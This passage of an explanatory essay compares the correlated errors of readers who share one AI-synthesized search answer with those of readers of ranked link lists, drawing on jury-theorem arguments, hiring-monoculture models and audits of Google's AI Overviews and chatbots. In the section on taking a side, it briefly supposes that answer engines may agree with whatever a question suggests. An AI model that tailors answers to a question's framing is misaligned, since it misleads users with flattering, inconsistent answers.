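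Elections have a threshold too. Suppose a candidate is on course to win by 50,000 votes, and 100,000 of their supporters would switch to the other side if they believed a false claim. If 20% of them believe it, the margin shrinks by 40,000 and the candidate still wins. If they all believe it, the candidate loses. Real margins can be small enough for this to matter. Mor Naaman, whose team found that biased AI writing suggestions can shift people's views on social issues, told Science News that flipping an election could take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

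But a threshold can also favor the shared answer. If the hospital can absorb only 100 needless visits, the independent readers overload it every time, by about 100 visits. The shared answer overloads it by 900 visits 9% of the time, for an average overload of 81 visits, which is slightly better. Correlation also helps when a single mistake causes all the harm. Among 1,000 independent readers, someone is almost always wrong, whereas readers of the shared answer are all correct 91% of the time.

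Five everyday queries show how differently the test can come out.

| Query | How harm grows with the number of people wrong | Which does less harm |
|---|---|---|
| When is the next full moon? | In proportion | Shared answer |
| Is there a campfire ban in this forest today? | Little after the first few people, if one fire can burn the forest | Shared answer, even if it is no more accurate than the readers |
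| Should I go to hospital with a tick bite? | In proportion, until needless visits fill the hospital | Usually the shared answer, but independent readers if the hospital can cope with 200 needless visits and not with 1,000 |
| Is my bank about to fail? | Suddenly, once withdrawals exceed the bank's cash | Independent readers, if the bank can survive 200 withdrawals |
| Did this candidate vote to cut pensions? | Suddenly, once enough votes switch to change the winner | Independent readers, unless the race is so close that a fifth of them could change the result |

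Most everyday queries probably resemble the first one, so the defenders' argument is strong. The last two kinds are rarer, but one failure could do more harm than a great many wrong dates for the full moon. That harm also depends on people acting at about the same time, so an operator can prevent some of it by correcting the answer quickly. Google's policy of limiting AI Overviews on breaking news should also keep these summaries off some queries that could start a bank run.

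### Following a leader without losing the crowd

Majority decisions look like the hardest case for defenders of a single synthesized answer, but Estlund (1994) offers them some help. In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, he pointed out that the theorem allows voters to share influences. It requires only that knowing one voter is right does not change the probability that another is right, and voters who listen to the same opinion leader can sometimes meet that condition.

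In Estlund's example, the leader is right 80% of the time and two voters, on their own, are each right 55% of the time. When the voters start to defer a little, they each agree with the leader on 60% of questions, up from the 53% that chance would produce, and their own accuracy rises to 60%. Estlund chose the probabilities so that both voters are right on 36% of questions, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so they are still independent of each other. If the same held for a group of 101 voters, the majority's accuracy would rise from 84% to about 98%.

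The deference has to be selective, though. Estlund imagines someone who follows the New York Times editorials seven times out of ten but is no better than chance at choosing which seven. If the editorials are right 70% of the time, this voter is right only 58% of the time, and two such voters' errors are correlated. When leader and voters are all better than chance, deference preserves independence only if voters are right at least as often as they agree with the leader, so complete deference to a fallible leader always destroys independence.

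Readers of synthesized answers would find that standard hard to meet. Suppose the answers to yes-or-no questions are right 91% of the time and a reader accepts 95% of them. To satisfy Estlund's condition, the reader would have to be right at least 95% of the time, so at least nine in ten of their rejections would have to be correct.

Estlund's example also doesn't extend to large crowds. The two voters are right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right and 50% of the time when the leader is wrong. If thousands of people vote like this, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the majority is nearly always right when the leader is right and right half the time when the leader is wrong, so it is right about 90% of the time overall. A group of 101 still gains from the leader, but a group of 1,001 would have been right 99.9% of the time without one. Two voters can stay independent by tending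 to make their mistakes on different questions, but thousands of people cannot all offset each other's mistakes in this way.

The main reply to Estlund concerns how much people will defer. In *Are good leaders truly good?*, Cato and Inoue (2022) argue that voters pay more attention to leaders who are usually right, so a good leader is more likely than a bad one to destroy voters' independence. Perfectly rational voters who knew everyone's accuracy would ignore a leader less accurate than themselves and always follow a more accurate one. By that logic, readers who are right 80% of the time should always follow an answer that is right 91% of the time, and their majority would then also be right 91% of the time, however many readers there were.

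Cato and Inoue get a similar result when people defer only a little. Their voters are right 55% of the time alone, so the copying threshold is only about 9%. If each voter has a 20% chance of following a leader who is right 80% of the time, copying exceeds the threshold, and the majority of a very large group is right only 80% of the time. If each voter instead has a 5% chance of following a leader who is right 60% of the time, the majority is almost always right.

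Real voters are not fully independent even without a leader. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem than Condorcet's for such voters. It shows that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

### Who gains from a shared ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that two firms can hire worse people when they share a ranking, even a more accurate one. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Peng and Garg studied how applicants fare in a market with many firms. In their model, every firm prefers more able applicants but sees only a noisy estimate of each person's ability. Either all firms share one estimate per applicant, or each firm makes its own. Applicants take the offer they like best.

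When firms share an estimate, an applicant who clears the bar at one firm clears it at all of them, so in the basic model everyone who gets an offer ends up at their favourite firm. When firms judge separately, an applicant may clear the bar only at a firm they like much less, so applicants are better off on average under monoculture. Monoculture also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications, because extra applications help most when firms judge separately.

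The gains come with losses in the same model. Monoculture changes who is unemployed but not how many, because the number of jobs is fixed. Every firm rejects a strong applicant whom the shared estimate underrates. The firms also lose, because enough firms judging independently would collectively hire almost exactly the best applicants, however noisy each firm's judgment is, provided that extreme misjudgments are rare.

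Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied exclusion using real résumés. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a set, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been poor candidates. Peng and Garg fix the number of jobs, but Kim and colleagues count interviews. Exclusion can rise in their setup because one applicant can get many interviews.

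In search, the effect of a shared ranking depends on which side of the market the reader is on. Someone who asks an answer engine for a good plumber is like the firm, and the plumbers are like the applicants. If Peng and Garg's model carries over, a shared ranking lets the top-ranked plumbers choose the jobs they like best, while householders as a group get worse plumbers than if they had each judged for themselves.

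## The case that ranked lists never gave independent readers

One view is that web search never produced a population in which every reader looks into a question and reaches a separate judgment, although both critics and defenders of synthesized answers often use such a population as their point of comparison. Most people used the same search engine, opened the same few links, and read pages that had often copied from each other. If so, replacing the list with one text makes readers more alike, but only by degree, because their errors were already linked.

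### The same search engine and the same few links

Google handled 91% of the world's searches in October 2026, according to StatCounter data in Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). At that share, two searches picked at random both go to Google about 83% of the time. *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026) puts Google's yearly average between 89.8% and 92.6% since 2010. The smaller engines add less variety than their number suggests, because Yahoo and DuckDuckGo have taken their results from Microsoft's Bing. Search Engine Journal gives Bing about 5% of the market and notes that these figures leave out chatbots and searches inside Amazon or TikTok.

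Readers also concentrate on the top of the page. Earlier research cited by Grossman and colleagues found that more than 97% of clicks fall on the first page of results. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people rarely looked past the tenth result and often didn't look past the third. *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (Wu, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020) found in an eye-tracking experiment that people focused more on the top results when the page also showed a direct answer.

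Ranked lists are fairly stable. When Kirsten and colleagues sent Google the same queries two months apart, 45% of the pages in the ranked lists appeared both times, compared with 18% of the pages behind AI Overviews. So two people with the same question may be more likely to get the same sources from a list than from an AI Overview. But AI Overviews may not leave readers with more varied beliefs, since different pages can support the same sentence.

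### Ten links and one press release

Ten links to ten websites may all repeat one opinion. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman argues that the larger group isn't always more credible, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however many followers there are and however reliable the guru is.

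Goldman's test uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Once a reader knows that a press release makes some claim, finding a website that repeats it should multiply the reader's odds by

P(site repeats the claim, if it is true) / P(site repeats the claim, if it is false),

where both probabilities take it as given that the release makes the claim. If the site would repeat the claim either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

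Suppose a company announces that its new lawn feed kills moss, and ten sites in a ranked list repeat the claim. The reader starts with even odds that it is true. If companies make such announcements for 80% of the feeds that work and 20% of those that don't, the announcement alone raises the odds to 4 to 1. How much the ten links add depends on how the sites operate.

| What each of the ten sites does | Odds that the feed works | Probability |
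|---|---|---|
| Tests the feed itself, and is right 80% of the time | About 4 million to 1 | Over 99.9999% |
| Repeats 90% of true releases and 60% of false ones | 231 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Repeats every release | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Repeats 40% of releases, chosen without regard to truth | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The last row shows that a site can be selective and still add nothing. The second row is more favorable to the list, because it shows that sites can help by weeding out some of the false releases, even if they do no tests of their own. Goldman allows for this kind of partial independence, in which someone starts from another person's reasons, looks for flaws and finds none. But the sites have to check separately, because ten sites that all phone the same professor count as one check.

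A reader usually can't tell which row applies. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may assume that one expert's opinion has no bearing on another's. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are so often influenced by the same third parties. His caution seems right for the web, where copying is so easy. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which 80% of 45 blogs that denied climate science cited a single blog about polar bears, whose author had done no original research. It is much less clear how often the top ten links for an ordinary query share an origin.

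### Whether readers notice the copying

Readers could protect themselves by discounting repeated sources, but in experiments most do so weakly or not at all. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people made-up news articles about Japan's economy. One group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. The other two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The optimistic articles each cited a different expert for one of these groups and all cited the same expert for the other.

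Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving. Citing four different experts raised the average rating 15 points above that of the group that read two articles, and citing one expert four times raised it 13 points. The two-point difference was well within chance. Most readers could pick out the experts' names afterwards, so they had seen the repetition and still gave the repeated citations full weight.

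They might have had a good reason. If four journalists each vetted the same expert, their choice of that expert is some evidence, much like the second row of the table. So Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays by students, who lacked the expertise to vet anyone. The increases were 12 points for different sources and 11 for a repeated one.

In a later study, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister and colleagues (2025) showed 78 American adults social media posts about 60 real claims. Most people responded about equally to independent and shared sources, but 23% consistently found independent ones more persuasive. Connor Desai and colleagues then tested longer runs of posts about genetically modified crops. The first few posts had similar effects whether they cited one expert or several. As the number of posts grew to ten, confidence kept rising among people who saw new experts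 but levelled off among those who saw the same one again.

That is mildly encouraging for a page of ten links, but every post in that experiment named its expert, and a site that copies a press release often doesn't mention it. Labels may help. According to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), people gave more weight to true consensus than to false consensus once researchers made clear that the independent sources had used different data and methods. Search engines don't normally give readers this information. When sources copy each other, readers' errors become correlated whether or not readers notice the copying, but those who don't notice also become more confident and have less reason to look further.

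### Single answers before language models

In January 2014, ten years before AI Overviews, Google introduced featured snippets, which gave some questions a single prominent answer taken from one page. By 2017 they appeared on about 15% of queries, or roughly 750 million a day, according to figures in Danny Sullivan's *Google's "One True Answer" problem* (Search Engine Land).

Sullivan gave the problem that name because Google presented one of its ten links as if it settled the matter, and sometimes chose terribly. Asked whether Barack Obama was planning a coup, Google featured a page claiming that he was. Fortune (2017) described another snippet, taken from a fundamentalist website, that called the disappearance of the dinosaurs a myth meant to indoctrinate children. In 2014, Google had featured a snippet saying Obama was king of the United States. After Search Engine Land reported the mistake,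 Google began using that report as its source for the same claim.

People searching on a screen could scroll past the Obama coup snippet to an ABC News story debunking it. Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, read out only the snippet. Sullivan proposed dropping snippets from typed searches so that people would have to compare the links, but he expected Google to keep them because spoken answers were so useful, as when he asked his own speaker, with the fridge open, whether guinea pigs can eat grapes.

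In a post the following year, Google conceded that it had given too little weight to authoritative sources on rare and fringe queries. It also cited an outside test in which snippets and similar formats were 97.4% accurate, and said it did not mean them to be anyone's sole source. Google acknowledged in the same post that people who asked whether reptiles are good pets got a snippet saying they are, while people who asked whether reptiles are bad pets got one saying they are bad. Such differences make readers' beliefs more varied, but not because anyone has weighed the evidence.

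Researchers described the drawbacks of direct answers before chatbots could search the web. In *Conversational Search* (2020), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Martin Potthast described a trade-off between the speed and convenience of a direct answer and the risk of errors and "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making", meaning that people consider fewer possibilities before they decide. He added that voice systems usually don't indicate that other answers exist. He developed the argument with Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein in *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021), which traces how search engines went from compiling sources, to recommending a single source, to extracting an answer from it. They argue that this convenience has greater drawbacks for both users and developers than they might expect.

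For the guinea pig question, the change is smaller than it looks. A snippet gave everyone one page's answer, while an AI Overview usually draws on several pages and may be broader. The larger change is that more questions now get a single answer shown to everyone. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews on about half of ordinary queries, more than three times Sullivan's figure for snippets, although the two samples are not strictly comparable.

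### A thousand readers worth about five

If the errors of 1,000 people who use ranked lists have a correlation of 0.2, their judgments are equivalent to about 5 independent judgments (1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2)).

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. No published study seems to have measured it for people using ranked lists, and the nearest figures, 0.39 and 0.21, come from panels of AI models. Measuring it would mean having a few hundred people search for answers to the same few hundred questions and recording who gets which ones wrong. The result could change the estimate a good deal, since the 1,000 readers would be worth about 20 independent judgments at a correlation of 0.05 but only 2.5 at 0.4.

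A rough model shows that 0.2 is plausible. Suppose each reader opens one link and believes it, and the ten pages make their errors independently. The correlation between two readers' errors is the chance that they opened the same link. If clicks are spread evenly over the ten links, that chance is 0.1, and 1,000 readers are equivalent to about ten independent judgments, one for each page. If 40% of readers open the first link, 20% the second and 10% the third, and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven, the correlation is 0.22. Copying between the pages would raise it. Readers who open several links or already know something about the subject would lower it.

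The first few independent judgments provide most of the benefit of averaging, so 1,000 list readers still gain from having the equivalent of five, even if most of their independence had gone before synthesized answers arrived. In the earlier example of 1,000 people whose estimates are typically off by 20, averaging cuts the expected squared error from 400 to 0.4 if their errors are unrelated, and to about 80 if the errors have a correlation of 0.2. The list readers therefore still get four-fifths of the possible improvement. If they all adopt one shared estimate that is no better than their own, they lose that improvement and the expected squared error returns to 400.

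The calculation also helps defenders of synthesized answers, because it lowers the standard a shared answer has to meet. A shared answer with a typical error of 9 would match the list readers, whereas matching 1,000 fully independent people would require a typical error of no more than about 0.6.

The same holds for majority votes. In the top-heavy model, if each page is right 80% of the time, the majority of readers is right on about 91% of yes-or-no questions. Oumi's test happened to find the same accuracy for AI Overviews. If clicks were spread evenly over the ten links, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. So whether a shared answer is more accurate than the majority it replaces may depend on how many people used to click below the first two links, as well as on how good the answer is.

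### The few who find the disagreement

Critics of synthesized answers can reply that a ranked list includes pages that disagree, and a few people will find them even if most stop at the first link. If each reader has a 1% chance of reading far enough down to find a page that contradicts the top result, the chance that none of 1,000 readers finds it is about 1 in 23,000. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) found that 10–15% of the responses in search results were wrong, so on health questions a wrong page will often have a correct one near it.

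Ten people out of 1,000 barely affect an average or a vote, but they can complain to the website, write a rebuttal or tell their friends. The effective number of judgments therefore does not reflect their importance. A small minority can correct a population's mistake, as two researchers did when they revived the bacterial theory of ulcers.

However, the minority has to include someone who would object. Sullivan pointed out that people who search for whether Obama is planning a coup may be pleased to hear that he is, while those most likely to report the answer never type the query. Readers also can't find disagreement in a list if all ten results copy the same press release. The reply is also weaker against AI Overviews than against a smart speaker that reads out one answer, because Google still shows the list below the overview.

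## How alike the answers are, within one search engine and across companies

In the examples so far, all 1,000 readers of a synthesized answer read the same text, but two real users who type the same words into an answer engine can get different sources, different sentences and occasionally opposite conclusions. The case against a single answer holds only if readers still make the same mistakes when the text varies.

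### The same query, sent twice

In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues took 100 of their 11,500 test queries and sent each one to Google twice at the same moment, for every combination of two devices and two American cities. They compared the sources using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pages that two sets share by the number of distinct pages across both. Two sets of ten pages that share eight score 8/12, or 0.67. They also ran each query twice through Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, with web search on.

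| Two searches for the same query | AI Overview | Ranked list | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same device, same city | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Same device, different city | 0.64 | 0.76 | – |
| Different device, same city | 0.55 | 0.69 | – |
| Different device, different city | 0.55 | 0.67 | – |

Two readers in the same city with the same kind of phone therefore get AI Overviews that share about eight in ten sources. If one of them switches to a laptop, they share about seven in ten. The ranked list varies less than the AI Overview in every row.

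Small changes of wording affect the results more than a change of city does. Grossman and colleagues edited 200 queries without altering their meaning, for example by writing "what's" for "what is" or adding a question mark. They compared the results using rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of each list. For AI Overviews, the overlap was 0.69 with identical queries and 0.49 with edited ones. For the ranked list, it was 0.86 and 0.74. Two strangers with the same question would seldom phrase it identically, so the lower figures are probably closer to the overlap between the results they would see.

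Grossman and colleagues see this inconsistency as a problem for society because people with the same question get different information. But people who worry about shared error might welcome it, since differing answers are less likely to all be wrong in the same way.

### Conclusions that change within minutes

Kirsten and colleagues compared conclusions as well as sources. They put 209 yes-or-no questions to AI Overviews and four other systems, repeated each question after five minutes and after a day, and had a language model classify the replies as affirmative, negative or mixed. After five minutes, replies from Perplexity's Sonar changed category on 27% of the questions, the highest rate of any system. The rate for AI Overviews was 17% in one round of tests and 11% in another. Rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o were between 9% and 20%.

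One question was whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. It doesn't, and one AI Overview had the correct answer. Overviews generated five minutes later and the next day had the wrong one.

Kirsten and colleagues chose unusually unsettled questions, keeping only those for which a separate language model put the chance of "yes" between 40% and 60%. Even so, two people asking Google the same question five minutes apart would have got the same kind of answer at least 83% of the time. The systems hardly differ on settled facts. When the researchers asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, all five systems were right every time, except for one AI Overview that named Atlanta as the capital of Georgia.

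They also labelled the top ten results of the ranked list for each of the 209 questions. All ten fell into the same category for only 16% of the questions. Some of the remaining questions don't show real disagreement, because a snippet that fails to address the question counts as mixed. Still, a reader of the list can see at once that sources differ. An answer engine may give one reader one answer and the next reader the opposite answer, so the population keeps some variety of belief without anyone learning that there is a dispute.

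### Taking a side

Many questions have no right answer, and for these the concern is epistemic diversity. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. Of the AI Overviews returned for these questions, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no. Google's systems took a stance on topics including whether armies should use robots, whether governments should restrict meat to limit global warming, and whether immigration laws need reform. Only 5.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses opened this way, so answers written by a language model don't have to begin with a yes or a no.

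The 33.4% figure describes only the opening words. An AI Overview can begin with "yes" and still set out both sides further down, where people who read only the first sentence won't see them.

The systems show signs of leaning toward "yes". Across the five that Kirsten and colleagues tested, 55% of replies to the yes-or-no questions were affirmative and 19% negative. The correct answer may have been "yes" more often. But if the systems tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, people who phrase it in opposite ways will get opposite answers, as happened with Google's featured snippets on whether reptiles make good or bad pets. Beliefs across the population would then stay varied, but the variety would come from how people worded their questions.

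### Less varied text

Aral and colleagues found that the text of AI Overviews is less varied than that of ranked lists. They measured variety within a single page of results, so their finding is compatible with answers that change from one search to the next. They turned each sentence or bullet point of an AI Overview, and each snippet on the results page, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the distances between all pairs within the same overview or list.

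Ten snippets by ten authors will usually differ more from one another than ten sentences by one writer on one subject. If Google gave everyone a different but coherent answer, each answer would still score low on diversity.

Embeddings are also poor at detecting contradiction, so a similarity measure based on them can miss the differences that matter most for shared error. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, compared a statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory with a statement that he is not. A widely used embedding model gave the two a similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical.

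Kirsten and colleagues listed the topics that any system raised in reply to a query and checked which systems covered each one. The ranked list covered 78% of them on average, and the synthesized answers between 71% and 78%. The gap was clear only on the queries where the systems agreed least, with the ranked list covering 67% of topics and AI Overviews 55%. Many of these queries were ambiguous or incomplete, such as "when is a gene", so the loss of range seems to affect mainly people whose question could mean several things.

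### Different sources, the same claim

Two AI Overviews can share few sources and still give the same answer. If forty websites recommend mowing a lawn no shorter than three inches, any eight of them will support that advice. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, most of the pages that AI Overviews drew on were different, but the share of topics the answers covered had hardly changed.

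Grossman and colleagues found that pairs of AI Overviews with fewer sources in common also tended to have fewer words in common, with a correlation of 0.62 between the two kinds of overlap. But two texts can make the same claim in different words, and neither audit compared repeated answers claim by claim.

A long list of sources can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua in December 2025, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but only one contained the claim, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account.

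Random variation between answers protects a population only if the errors are also random. Suppose an answer engine is right 91% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and 1,000 readers each get a freshly written answer and believe it. The wrong answers, 9% of the total, can arise in several ways.

| How the wrong answers arise | Error correlation | Effective number of independent judgments | Share of questions the majority gets wrong |
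|---|---|---|---|
| A 9% chance of error on every question | 0 | 1,000 | Practically none |
| A 30% chance of error on 30 questions in 100, none on the rest | 0.23 | 4.3 | Practically none |
| A 75% chance of error on 12 questions in 100, none on the rest | 0.73 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Certain error on 9 questions in 100, none on the rest | 1 | 1 | 9% |

The answers in the third row vary a good deal, since a quarter of readers get the right answer even to the questions the engine handles worst. But the majority still does worse than if everyone read one fixed text, because variation helps the majority only on questions the engine gets right more often than wrong.

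The best evidence on which row is realistic comes from small models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. The average correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, which made the ten together equivalent to about 1.4 independent judgments. The answer the market favoured was right on 67.6% of questions, slightly below the 70.2% for a single copy alone. Markets of up to forty copies did no better.

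More randomness helped a little. A model's temperature setting controls how freely it departs from its most likely words. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but the model was right only 62% of the time.

These figures probably overstate the problem for search. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The copies also answered from memory, whereas an answer engine reads somewhat different pages each time. Nobody seems to have measured how often an AI Overview that misleads one reader also misleads the next. In the Soria example, readers who asked at different times came away with different beliefs, which shows that some errors vary.

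### Popular or obscure, credible or doubtful

If answer engines relied on a few popular websites, an error on one of them would reach more people. The audits differ on whether the sites cited in AI Overviews are more popular than those in the ranked list.

| Audit | When the searches ran | Ranking of websites | Share of sources from the 1,000 most popular sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | October 2024 to November 2025 | Cisco Umbrella | Higher for AI Overviews |
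| Kirsten and colleagues | September 2025 | Tranco | 34% for AI Overviews, 38% for the list |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | Tranco | 36.5% for AI Overviews, 37.8% for the list |

Aral and colleagues ran most of their searches in the autumn of 2025, close to the other two audits, so timing explains little of this. The choice of countries may explain more, because they searched from 243 countries and territories, while the other figures come from searches in the United States. In a small country, the ranked list may include local websites that are obscure by global standards, which would make AI Overviews look more mainstream.

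The measures differ too. Cisco ranks websites by how often devices on its network look up their addresses, while Tranco is a ranking designed for academic research. Aral and colleagues also averaged the shares query by query. When they pooled all the results, 23.3% of the websites behind AI Overviews fell outside Cisco's top million, against 21.2% of those in the ranked lists, which is the opposite of the averaged result. The pooled figures may be misleading if they include ranked lists for queries that got no AI Overview. These explanations remain guesses until someone reruns one audit's queries using the other's ranking.

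The differences are small across all sources but larger among the sources in first place. Grossman and colleagues found that the top result in the ranked list came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites on 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in an AI Overview and 32.6% for the first source from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's figure is lower partly because some publishers block the crawler that Google uses to find material for it. The New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and 18 other well-known publishers never appeared among its sources for this reason.

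The audits agree that synthesized answers cite less credible sources than ranked lists do. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer sources rated high by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, and more rated low. Grossman and colleagues used the same ratings for queries about American politicians. Of the rated sources, 11.4% were questionable for AI Overviews, 15.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10.6% for the ranked list. Synthesized answers also cited government and university websites less often.

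The gap between AI Overviews and the list is less than one percentage point, which is a weak reason to expect more errors, especially since the website had rated only about half the sources in one audit and a fifth in the other. Neither kind of rating shows whether sources are independent.

### Asking a second company

A reader who distrusts one answer can ask another company's model. The second opinion is most useful if the two models make different mistakes.

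Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong option. They used the recorded answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. The newest models they name date from late 2024. The Stanford leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, so random choice among them would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

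Models from the same company matched more often than others, and so did models built on the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they had different makers and architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although neither company has announced a connection between them.

Kim and colleagues then used some models to grade the answers of others. Each grading model overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Someone who asks one chatbot to check another's work faces the same problem.

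### Forecasts by three models

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) covers forecasts instead of facts. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events, and all had resolved by the end of 2025. In three studies, Spiro tested whether models from different companies make the same errors, whether human forecasters have picked up those errors, and whether people and models err on the same subjects.

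In the first study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of 568 yes-or-no events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the standard formula, three models with that correlation are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models (Spiro's figure is 1.3). The models answered in 2025, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. But the correlation was still 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly and with suspicious confidence.

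The figure is less striking than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All forecasters of an event share its outcome, and that alone produces a high correlation. If two people independently picked every forecast at random between 0% and 100%, and half the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75.

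So averaging the three models removes little of their error, as the 1.2 implies, but much of what remains may come from the unpredictability of the events themselves. Spiro compares the 0.77 with earlier estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, which is fair only if the earlier research defined error in the same way. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

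In the second study, Spiro looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and compared the Metaculus community's forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts had moved slightly toward the models' later forecasts (a correlation of 0.20). But they had also moved toward the actual outcomes, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models' separate influence was too small to distinguish from zero.

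This null result is weak evidence. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also far more accurate than these models, so they have less reason than most people to defer to them. And nobody could have consulted GPT-4o in February 2023, because it came out in May 2024, a problem Spiro doesn't raise.

In the third study, Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and compared how much people and models overestimated the likelihood of events in each. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, for example, both overestimated by 25 percentage points. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28. Chance could easily have produced this change, because there were only five subjects and one of them had only six questions from the later period.

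Spiro concludes that the models learned their biases from human writing. If so, they add few new errors to a population but may make existing ones harder to correct. A person with a mistaken hunch might once have met a colleague who disagreed, but a model trained on the same public discussion is more likely to confirm the hunch.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

Two models' errors can be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 5% of easy questions wrong and 55% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Even if their errors on any given question are independent, the correlation over the whole test is 0.30.

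The same goes for choosing the same wrong option. Suppose three-quarters of the models that err choose the most tempting of three wrong options, and the rest divide evenly between the other two. Two unrelated models that both err will then choose the same option 59% of the time, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a general version of this objection. They are partly criticizing their own work, since Garg co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan co-wrote the original paper on algorithmic monoculture. They argue that claiming models agree too much requires a baseline for how much models should agree, and that researchers have to choose that baseline.

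To show how much the choice matters, they reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each answer option's difficulty, then measures the remaining correlation. Accounting for difficulty removed much of the apparent excess and turned some of it slightly negative.

A second experiment shows that this correction can hide the similarity within a group of near-identical models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the leftover correlation fell to the level of noise, although those models presumably share much of their design and training. The method infers difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so it treated anything OpenAI's models all got wrong as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that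 a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement.

They conclude that the Stanford data are not enough to tell whether those models are unusually alike. In the Hugging Face data they find some real likeness, because models from the same maker cluster together. Kohli avoided the circularity by measuring difficulty from outside the models, using disagreement among human labellers, and found that difficulty explained little of the correlation.

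If every engine gets a question wrong, asking a second one won't help the reader, whatever caused the shared error. The baseline matters for judging whether answer engines have made readers more alike, since a question that is hard for everyone would also have misled many readers of a ranked list.

### Where the likeness comes from

All the large companies train their models on much of the same public web. Spiro suggests this as one reason the models' errors coincide, along with similar architectures and preference training, but doesn't test which matters most.

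Preference training comes after a model has learned to predict text. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind. Begin and colleagues measured the effect by comparing Tulu 3 models, an open family that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, before and after this step. The error correlation between separate runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion.

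Their explanation is that the training pushes a model toward the most popular kind of answer, so repeated runs give the same answer more often. The same training also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so it made fewer errors, though those errors were more alike.

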